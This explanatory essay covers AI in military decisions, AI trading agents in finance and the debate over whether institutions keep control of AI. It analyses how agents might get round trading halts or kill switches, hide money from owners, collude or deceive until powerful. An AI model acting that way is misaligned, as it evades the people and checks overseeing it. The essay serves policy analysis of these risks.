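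People can also make fatal mistakes by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Psychologists call the tendency to reject a machine's output algorithm aversion.

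Language models can broaden or narrow a commander's view, depending partly on when she uses them. In peacetime, analysts have months to run a simulation a thousand times and argue about the results. In a crisis, the same model might produce three options for someone with ten minutes to choose. Keay's case is much stronger for peacetime analysis than for crisis decisions.

### Would officers overrule a model?

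Requiring a commander's approval protects against bad advice only if she sometimes withholds it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries defer to AI. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

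People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge become overconfident about what AI can do, while experts know when to question it. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right.

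Soldiers may behave differently from the general public. In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets changed their answers roughly 40% less often. (The paper gives rates of 14% and 23% in one place and 6.5% and 11.6% in another, but the relative gap is similar.) The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. That description made almost no difference to the civilians.

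This suggests that training can teach officers when to trust a system. But the cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds they were right 77% of the time, while the civilians were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. People who are good at a task have less reason to take advice about it. An officer judging a model's summary of 10,000 reports can't check it by looking, as the cadets could with aircraft.

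The experiments were also brief, whereas an officer may work for months with a system that is almost always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Petrov's distrust of the Soviet satellites in 1983 fits that pattern. More accurate military AI would prevent many mistakes, but officers might miss a larger share of those that remained.

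### Who sets the limits

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said this in some form, all except Israel and North Korea.

Such a promise covers the final decision but not necessarily the information and options that lead up to it. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further and promised to keep a person "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. It still does not specify how much a model may select or summarise before a person passes the information on. Kimball points out that governments have not agreed on what keeping a human in the loop means or how to hold one another to it. He proposes regular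 reports on how each military uses AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

A company that supplies a model for other military uses may try to set its own limits. Anthropic had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million but refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and objected to a private supplier deciding what its forces could do. On 27 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government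 had previously reserved for foreign adversaries.

Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports her finding that Anthropic had no hidden access to the models it supplied for national security systems. She also noted that Hegseth called the company a risk only days after proposing to force it to provide its technology.

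In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, two to one. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from performing tasks that the department considered necessary and permitted by the contract. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that these made no difference. The ruling lets the department continue removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

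Both sides had a point about control. A supplier that builds restrictions into a model can prevent a government from misusing it, but also gains influence over military operations that no voter gave it. Without such restrictions, the limits are the law and the government's own rules, which the government can often change.

The dispute also offers some evidence about whether a military can take back work it has given to a model. The Defense Department was reportedly still using Claude in the Iran campaign about a month after Trump's order, but it did begin to remove the model, and other companies were willing to supply a replacement. If the department switches to Grok, its planners will still depend on a language model, though no longer on Anthropic's.

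## AI agents in financial markets, from 2024

When financial firms delegate work to AI systems that trade with one another, a decision that makes sense for each firm can do great damage if all the firms make it at once. Jonathan Hall raised this risk in May 2024 as a member of the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body that watches for threats to the UK's financial system. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) asked whether firms' use of AI models could make markets less stable.

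According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2024), he was concerned that complex models can fail unpredictably, as when a model mistakes a picture of a panda for a gibbon after a change too small for a person to see. He was also concerned that a model with no aim except profit might collude with other models or destabilise the market, because causing price swings can be profitable.

### What financial firms let agents do

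The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across the largest economies, published a draft report on AI in June 2026. CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of financial respondents were adopting AI agents, including 29% that were only running pilots and 23% that had gone further.

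British figures from October 2026 look much higher. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, found that 80% of respondents had deployed agents. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that this figure describes the 105 firms that completed the full survey, out of 196 that took part, not the whole sector.

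Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm summary, says that most of these agents only recommend actions, while people make the decisions and carry them out. Only 2% of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy, which is about two firms if the figure covers the same 105. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise taking all adoption claims "with a pinch of salt" because nobody has clearly defined what counts.

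Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and that consumers let agents recommend purchases but still made the payments themselves. She warned that this could change quickly.

A survey that counts firms could miss a large shift to trading by AI agents. The ten largest respondents in the British survey ran 43% of all the AI systems reported and 62% of the most important ones. If three of those ten let agents trade, the share of firms doing so would rise by only a few percentage points, but agents might then handle a large part of the market's trading. At meetings with the Bank of England in late 2025, participants from banks and insurers said that their risk departments' caution might delay deployment, according to the Bank's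 *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026).

### Herding on a shared model

Herding means that many market participants make the same trade at the same time. If 100 traders each have a 5% chance of selling on any given day and decide independently, about five sell on an average day, and more than ten sell on only about 1% of days. The chance that all 100 sell on the same day is about 1 in 10¹³⁰.

If all 100 traders instead follow one model that gives everyone the same answer, nobody sells on 95% of days and everybody sells on the other 5%, about one trading day a month. The average is still five sellers a day. A regulator who examined any single trader would find a 5% chance of selling in both cases and see nothing wrong.

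Even if only 40 of the traders follow the model and the other 60 decide for themselves, there is still a 5% chance that at least 40 sell on the same day. If the market has enough buyers for 20 sellers a day, the 40 who share a model will overwhelm it about once a month, while independent traders will almost never do so.

The review *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) connects this to an old argument for markets, that they can produce sensible prices even when individual traders are naive, provided the traders' errors are independent. Agents that run the same model or learned from similar data may make the same errors, which would not cancel out.

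Agents that share a model do not always make the same trade. A pension fund and a hedge fund give the model different instructions and hold different assets, and language models often answer the same question differently when asked twice. If agents sell a share too cheaply, anyone with cash can profit by buying it. Herding therefore becomes dangerous when something triggers many agents at once and too few buyers are willing to hold on until prices recover.

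In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve system, tested whether language models herd. They adapted an experiment that other economists had run with people, in which each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or does nothing.

Copying is usually a mistake in this kind of market. For example, an asset is equally likely to be worth $0 or $100, and each trader gets a hint about its value that is right 70% of the time. The first trader gets a good hint and buys, so the price rises to $70. The second trader gets a bad hint. The two hints cancel out, so she values the asset at $50 and should sell at $70. She gains nothing by copying the first trader, because the price already reflects his hint.

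Herding makes sense only if the price has moved too little. After two purchases based on good hints, a trader with a bad hint should value the asset at $70. If the price has reached only $60, because other traders doubt that the buyers know anything, she should ignore her own hint and buy.

Hansen and Lee found that the models relied mostly on their own private information and made more rational decisions than people had. When explicitly guided to maximise profit, the models herded where doing so was profitable. They also showed some human biases.

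This result is reassuring about panics that spread because traders copy one another, but it is much weaker evidence about shared models, because every trader in the experiment received a separate hint. Agents that read the same news report have, in effect, the same hint. If each agent sensibly acts on a hint to sell, they all sell, even though none is copying another.

Regulators have begun to study agents that interact in a larger market. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that Breeden responded in April to a complaint from Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. She told the committee that the Bank was running simulations focused on herding. In June she added that it was running experiments with the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International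 Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. She gave no results, but the design matters, since Hansen and Lee's models behaved differently when their instructions changed.

### Collusion that nobody programmed

Traders collude when they hold back from competing so that they can share a larger profit. For example, two traders might both know that a share is worth $10 more than its price. Every 1,000 shares they buy between them raises the price by $1, and both pay the day's closing price.

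| What they do | Shares each buys | Rise in price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3,333 | $6.67 | $11,111 |
| Both hold back | 2,500 | $5.00 | $12,500 |
| One holds back and the other does not | 2,500 and 3,750 | $6.25 | $9,375 and $14,063 |

When both traders hold back, they earn more and the price ends up further from what the share is worth, so the people who sold to them lose out. Either trader could make an extra $1,563 by not holding back for a day. But if the other trader then competes on the following days, the first loses $1,389 a day compared with holding back, so two such days wipe out the gain.

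Algorithms may be able to collude without communicating, which people usually cannot do. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), using a simulated market where some traders knew more than others about an asset's value. The better-informed traders were programs that used reinforcement learning, meaning they learned by trial and error which actions brought the most reward. They learned to react too weakly to what they knew and earned more than competitive profits, "without agreement, communication or intent", as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* summarises. Prices became less informative, and the market became less liquid, so trades moved the price more.

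Dou and colleagues found two ways for this to happen. In one, the algorithms learned to punish a rival that traded too aggressively, as in the example above. This worked only when prices were not too efficient and the informed traders' advantage was not too great.

Trading algorithms can also collude through a learning error that researchers have called "artificial stupidity". An algorithm might trade aggressively, lose money because of other people's random orders, and wrongly learn that aggressive trading is unprofitable. If its rivals make the same mistake, they all trade cautiously and all profit from it, even though none of them punishes the others for competing. This kind of collusion persisted even in efficient markets. More capable agents might avoid the mistake and compete harder, but they might also be better at learning to punish rivals.

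Earlier experiments had found collusion among algorithms that set prices for goods, but it was less clear how quickly they learned to collude. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two identical firms whose algorithms used only market prices and their own firm's profits. The algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, which would take 137 years if prices changed once a day but less than 14 hours if they changed once a second. In 36% of the simulations, the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts enough to make a one-round cut unprofitable.

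The firms in Frick's experiment faced steady costs, predictable demand and no new competitors. Real markets are much less regular, which should make collusion harder to learn. All of these experiments also used algorithms that learn by repeated trial, not language-model agents, and none took place on a real exchange. The experiments do show that algorithms can learn to collude without being instructed to, which already poses a difficulty for regulators because competition law generally requires an agreement between the parties.

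### Deposit runs at machine speed

A bank lends out most of the money its customers deposit, so it cannot repay everyone at once. A bank with $100 million of deposits might hold $20 million in cash and $88 million in loans, and get only 80 cents on the dollar for loans it has to sell quickly. If customers withdraw $30 million, the bank uses its cash, sells $12.5 million of loans to raise the other $10 million, and can still repay everyone who stayed.

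If withdrawals exceed $52 million, the bank's remaining loans are worth less than its remaining deposits, and the customers who stayed lose money. A customer without deposit insurance should therefore stay if she expects withdrawals below $52 million and leave if she expects more, so a sound bank can fail because enough people expect it to.

People can already withdraw bank deposits very quickly. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, about a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, but regulators closed it first. Most of that money was above the deposit insurance limit.

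Most customers leave their savings where they are even when another bank pays slightly more, and banks rely on this. An AI agent told to keep its owner's money wherever it earns most would move it whenever another bank offered a better rate. If many customers used such agents, a bank could lose deposits quickly even if no one feared it would fail.

Agents that share a model could also make the same decision at the same time. If copies of one model managed 60% of the deposits in the example, the model's judgement alone would decide whether the bank survived. This could prevent a run, because copies that correctly judged the bank to be sound, and expected the others to agree, would have no reason to withdraw. But one wrong judgement, perhaps caused by a false news story, could empty the bank before its managers could correct the story.

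Deposit insurance removes most of the reason for households to join a bank run. The risk is greater for companies with large uninsured balances, if their treasurers let AI agents move money without asking them first. Few treasurers do so yet, and the argument for this risk still relies more on theory and on how people behaved in the 2023 bank runs than on evidence about agents.

### Dependence on a few providers

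Banks rent most of their computing power and many of their models from a few companies. In the British survey, the three largest cloud companies accounted for 79% of firms' reported relationships with cloud suppliers. The three largest companies that supply models over the internet accounted for 54% of relationships with suppliers of that kind. These figures do not measure how much work each supplier does. Lewis Silkin reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the most important AI systems.

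An outage is the simplest way for reliance on a single provider of critical software to cause trouble. Reuters' Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank cited recent failures of Microsoft's and Google's cloud services in arguing that firms should avoid such reliance.

A supplier's update to an AI model could be hard to notice. In the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of the group, which the Bank of England and the FCA formed from firms and other experts, said that suppliers often change their products at short notice and that firms have little control over this. If 40 banks test a model in March and the supplier alters it in June, all 40 may start to behave differently on the same morning, though none has tested the new version.

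Buying from different suppliers only partly helps. Members of the consortium warned that failures could hit many firms at once even when their models differ, because the systems share other components and weak points. For example, two banks that use different models may run them in the same data centre.

Firms in the British survey described many of their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested a plan for leaving one. This dependence matters more for lasting influence than herding or collusion does, and it puts the suppliers in a strong position even if their models always work as intended.

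### What officials have concluded

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in February 2025 that wide use of generative AI could lead to herding, and that agents told to maximise profit might settle on strategies that amounted to coordinated market manipulation. In Britain, however, Hall told the Treasury Committee in October 2025 that AI posed no systemic risk to markets for the time being, though the Bank of England would keep watching for herding (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

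A year later the Bank of England sounded more worried. In a June 2026 speech, Breeden warned that agents could worsen market stress if they responded alike, especially if their objectives had drifted from what their developers or regulators wanted. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall said in November that autonomous trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

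The committee published its own assessment two weeks later. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents. It also warns that shared technologies and providers are tying financial firms more closely together. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee looked at what could happen when agents at different institutions react to similar information.

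Events outside finance did much to change the Bank's tone. LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns* quotes the committee's concern about AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems during tests. No trading agent had caused a crash. Breeden also called cyber attacks, which AI makes easier, her most immediate concern for financial stability, ahead of anything agents might do as traders. The warnings about herding and collusion are best read as describing what could go wrong if firms delegated much more than they do now, and none includes an estimate of how likely that is.

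### Would the safeguards work across many firms?

The FSB's June draft guidelines, which it presented as non-binding, recommended that firms require a person's approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set size. The draft also suggested that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt their personnel rules to them. The FSB dropped that idea from the final version in October, as PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports, and warned instead that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

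An approval threshold can limit what one faulty agent costs one firm, but it does much less to limit herding. If 100 firms each set the threshold at $1 million and their agents each sell $900,000 of the same share, the market has to absorb $90 million of sales that nobody approved.

Lowering the threshold to $500,000 would bring in 100 reviewers, but each would see only one modest sale that made sense for her own firm, and would not know about the other 99. Waiting for approval might slow the selling, which could help, but it would also delay purchases by other agents. Only someone who can see orders from many firms, such as an exchange or a regulator, could spot the danger.

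Breeden therefore raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the whole market. Exchanges already pause trading when prices fall too fast, as one in Chicago did during the Flash Crash. Such a pause does not depend on any firm noticing a fault, and it works outside the agents, so they cannot ignore it.

AI agents might be able to get around a trading halt. An agent instructed to cut its owner's risk by four o'clock could respond to a halt in London by selling something similar in New York, or a digital currency that trades all night. Agents that predicted a halt might also sell before it began. Regulators could reduce both problems by halting related markets together, but that requires cooperation between countries and also stops a lot of ordinary business.

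A kill switch that stopped only AI agents would be less disruptive but harder to build. Exchanges would have to know which orders came from agents, including orders that a person had nominally approved. If agents were the main buyers in a falling market, switching them off would also remove those buyers. Similarly, a firm that switches off its own agent halfway through a trade can be left with shares it never meant to keep.

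Another proposal is to govern AI agents through their access to the financial system. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, points out that agents need networks such as Visa and SWIFT to pay for anything, so withdrawing access could act as a kill switch even if nobody could reach the agent itself. The post suggests separate rules for agents' financial access, including compulsory registration, that would not affect people's own accounts. It argues that enforcement need not be perfect if enough payments pass through a few central networks.

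This proposal looks more useful against a single rogue agent than against a crash. Cutting off thousands of agents during a panic would stop payments that other firms were counting on, and could spread the panic. An agent that used its owner's account would also be hard to distinguish from the owner. But the proposal has the advantage that payment companies already know how to block accounts.

None of these switches would deal with collusion, because a market in which traders quietly hold back looks calm. To detect collusion, regulators would have to compare prices with those that competition should have produced, which they rarely know. Breeden mentioned building public policy goals into agents' objectives. A firm whose agent sacrificed profit for market stability would lose money to firms whose agents did not, so this would probably work only if regulators required it of every firm.

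Better information could help with most of these problems. The FCA expects firms to keep fallback options and to know how far they depend on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). It also wants firms to report serious AI failures and near misses. If five banks each reported that an agent had misread the same kind of news story, the FCA could spot a shared flaw that each bank had seen as a small, isolated fault.

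### From a crash to lasting influence

A market crash can ruin people and cause a recession without giving an AI system any lasting authority. Prices usually recover or settle, courts and regulators decide who owes what, and firms replace whatever failed. If people blamed a crash on AI agents, regulators would have a reason to restrict them, which would make lasting AI influence less likely.

For the opposite to happen, firms would have to keep using the agents after the crash because they had lost the staff who could do the work by hand or feared losing business to rivals. The crash would reveal this dependence, but most of it would have built up during the quiet years before.

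Regulators could also become dependent on AI, because they will need it to watch agents if those agents trade too fast for people to follow. The Paypers reports that the FCA is developing an agent to help supervise about 9,000 small firms in wholesale markets, and Breeden wants AI to transform how central banks monitor risk. These plans are sensible, since a supervisor without such tools would probably miss more. But if the supervisor's agent runs on the same model as the traders' agents, it may miss the same problems they do.

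An AI agent with money could also gain influence outside finance by buying computing power or hiring people. Bank Underground argues that AI systems cannot act on a large scale without financial access. Someone who expects capable systems to seek resources will find the prospect of an agent with such access more alarming than a crash. However, the money an agent trades with belongs to a firm or a customer, who can ask a bank or a court to freeze it. To prevent this, the agent would have to hide the money or persuade its owner not to act.

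The argument that a crash would give AI agents lasting influence is therefore weak. It is more plausible that years of competent service would lead to dependence on them, but agents in finance do not yet have such a record, and in the British survey almost no firm had given them broad autonomy. The most concrete warning sign is that many firms have not tested their exit plans, so they do not know whether they could replace a critical supplier.

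Breeden has suggested that regulators consider requiring key firms to keep separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from scratch. She also asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions, as Ukraine's banks have arranged to do since 2022. She had cyber attacks in mind, but the same measures would help a bank whose AI supplier had failed or whose agents it no longer trusted. A bank could start by testing whether it can run its payments for a day with the model switched off.

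## The argument that institutions will keep control, from 2025

Almost no financial firm has yet given AI agents broad autonomy, and some researchers expect most organisations to stay cautious for decades. The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but never had aims of their own. They think people can likewise keep AI as a tool, without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

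They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, and they describe what they consider the median outcome in a world with systems far more advanced than those of 2025. They exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis, so their argument covers finance, infrastructure and civilian government but not defence.

### Why use lags behind invention

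Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that forecasts of sudden change often merge. Invention produces a new method, such as the language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, and adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use it. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through society, which may require new laws, habits and ways of running a company. A better model could be released tomorrow, but a bank that wanted it to manage payments would still need software built around it, months of tests, approval from its risk committee and staff who knew when to distrust it.

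They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning in decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows one reason for caution. Epic, which sells medical records software, found the tool accurate in its own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This was a strong predictor in old records, but hospitals need the warning before a doctor makes the diagnosis.

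Self-driving cars illustrate what Narayanan and Kapoor call the "capability-reliability gap". The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any person after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by practising, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely expand each round of driving much beyond the last. Reliability is also harder to achieve in longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, it has to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

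Even when a technology works, organisations may need decades to benefit from it. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had done little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

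Regulation slows the riskiest uses further. Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to write rules as new dangerous uses appear, as American regulators did with circuit breakers after the Flash Crash. That approach depends on a society being able to recover from the first serious failure, as it could from the failures between 1979 and 2012. It is less suited to a slow build-up of dependence, because there may be no failure to prompt a new rule.

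### Control as a growing share of human work

Researchers who worry about superintelligence often assume that very capable systems will become powerful, and focus on giving those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to intervene earlier, by preventing capable systems from gaining much power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Narayanan discussed this view in October 2026 on the *Intelligence Isn't Power* episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

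In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that requiring a person to approve every action usually fails, because either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor takes the business. But they also don't want to leave safety decisions to the model. They recommend methods between these two extremes, many of them from older branches of engineering, such as regular audits, automatic monitoring, restricted access and actions that people can reverse. A bank could give its payments agent access to only one account, hold large payments for an hour so that staff can cancel them, and replace the agent with a fixed rule if it starts to behave oddly.

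Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as machines take over more tasks, a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI and specifying exactly what it should do. Most people did manual work before the Industrial Revolution, while many factory workers now monitor and program machines. They expect market forces to drive most of the shift towards controlling AI, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using.

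Monitoring is hard for people to do well, however. The operators in Ohio in 2003 did not notice that their alarms had stopped working, and people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate. If most jobs consisted of watching machines that rarely failed, many people could be formally in control without being ready to act. Among the methods Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, the most helpful are those that don't depend on someone's attention, such as restricting access.

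Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far outperform people who use AI. They argue that machines beat people at chess largely because of their speed, which matters much less in most work. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools and people keep control of the whole system. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

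The prediction is only about persuading people to act against their self-interest. The paper therefore gives little weight to experiments in which people merely state a belief or give a small sum to charity, since people often donate willingly. That is reasonable if the danger is that a chatbot talks someone into an obviously harmful act. But a risk committee that raises an agent's payment cap probably believes it is serving the bank's interests. An AI system could gain a lot of influence through such decisions even if the prediction is right.

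### Accidents, races and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on the companies that build and use AI to prevent accidents, with regulation where market incentives fall short. They admit that this might not be enough if one company became so large that its failure could bring down much of society, for instance because its agent controlled almost every consumer device. They see such a concentration of power as a bigger problem than the accident itself.

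Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues, fear that competition will gradually erode caution. "AI as Normal Technology" replies that industries have often raced to cut safety and that governments know how to stop them. American steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers could all cut safety because other people bore the cost of accidents, and because customers and workers could not judge safety for themselves. These races ended once inspections, liability and labelling made companies bear more of the cost.

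Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively and lost its licence, Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor think Waymo succeeded partly because it was safe. Four companies are a small sample, but the explanation is plausible because people can see a car crash and know which company to blame.

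They also give a counterexample. Competition from TikTok pushed other social media companies to fill their feeds with more algorithmic recommendations, and regulators responded slowly, partly because researchers still disagree about how much harm the feeds caused. A payments agent that loses a customer's money resembles the car. A bank that gradually loses the ability to operate without its agent resembles the social media feed, because nobody can say which day the harm occurred or easily prove who caused it. The history of safety regulation is therefore more reassuring about accidents than about gradual disempowerment.

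"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements then resolved the question. The chance of nuclear war is different, because no measurement can reveal how leaders will behave in the next ten years. Critics doubt that misalignment resembles the asteroid case, since the danger also depends on future choices about how to build and use AI.

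Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument against such a catastrophe is that organisations make a system prove itself in minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, so one that takes orders too literally should fail early. For example, if a robot asked to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off long before anyone let a similar machine run a factory.

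That is a good argument against a system that makes obvious mistakes, but it is much weaker against the kind Carlsmith describes, which behaves well until it has enough power. Such a system would pass every minor test and be given more responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception and add defences outside the model. These are real advantages, but how much they help depends on how well the methods work on systems more capable than today's.

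### Resilience instead of restriction

The two views of AI lead to conflicting policies. If the main danger is a superintelligent system, it makes sense to let only a few closely watched companies build the most powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor think this limit would be hard to enforce and would leave many organisations dependent on the same few models, so that one flaw could affect them all. They compare this risk with the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

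"AI as Normal Technology" favours resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. It recommends early warning systems, reports of AI failures, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, all of which would help whether or not its view of AI is right. It also supports competition and openly released models, but acknowledges that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

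"AI as Normal Technology" rejects probability estimates like Carlsmith's. An insurer can price car accidents because there have been many of them, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but no comparable record or model exists for AI catastrophes. This is a fair criticism of precise estimates, but it applies equally to confidence that the risk is very low. Governments still have to decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster whose probability nobody knows.

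### Three replies

One common reply is that software agents can spread much faster than electricity did because they need no new factories. A company can give an agent access to its email and accounts in an afternoon. *The Dot and the Swarm*, an essay by a teacher of management, adds that agents may also need less organisation than people expected. Its author had thought that managers would need time to design how groups of agents divided up their work, as they would design a company, but newer agents could organise the work themselves.

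The essay also describes personal agents that connect to their owners' email and financial records and act without waiting for instructions. One found a wrong project number in an email about a building permit and drafted a correction. Another found that an airline credit was about to expire and, when asked, contacted the airline to request an extension. Millions of people could adopt such agents without a risk committee discussing them.

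But an institution does not change just because its agents organise themselves. A bank's liability for wrong payments, its regulator's demands and its agreements with other banks stay the same however well its agents cooperate. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of American air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. The reply is therefore strongest for office work and programming, and weakest in critical domains.

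Another reply is that competition can override caution. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this, saying that a company that reviews every decision may be outcompeted by a less safe rival, but they expect cheaper forms of control to solve the problem. In the earlier illustration, where full review cost 83 cents per decision, automatic limits and spot checks might cost a cent or two, and few companies would give them up to save so little. These controls would prevent much of the recklessness that Critch describes, but they would not preserve the skills a company needs to operate without its agents.

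The reply most relevant to lasting influence is that slow adoption delays a transfer of influence but does not prevent it. Electrification took decades, and by the end hardly any factory or bank could work for long without electricity. People kept control despite that dependence because electricity makes no decisions and plenty of people know how to run a grid. If AI agents spread just as slowly through work that involves decisions, people could become equally dependent on systems that choose what to do.

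Slow adoption could even make the dependence harder to reverse. A bank that automates its cash management in three years still employs people who remember how to do the job. If automation takes thirty years, those people will have retired, unless the bank keeps training replacements. But thirty years would also give regulators time to require such training and test whether it worked. Narayanan himself has seen signs of dependence on suppliers. In the title of a July 2026 essay, he and Akash Kapur warn of "enterprise lock-in", in which companies cannot easily leave a supplier.

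Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that people will keep control forever. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but could not have predicted computers. They say they do not know what comes after the world they describe. Their argument is thus compatible with a serious long-term risk that arises gradually or after that world has arrived.

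### Adoption in 2026

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. Two publications from August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, show that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same question. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms will use AI in a little under five years. If it keeps growing by the same proportion every eight months, that will take less than three years. Either pace would be quick for a major technology, but the figure counts a firm that drafts advertisements with a chatbot in the same way as one that lets agents order its supplies.

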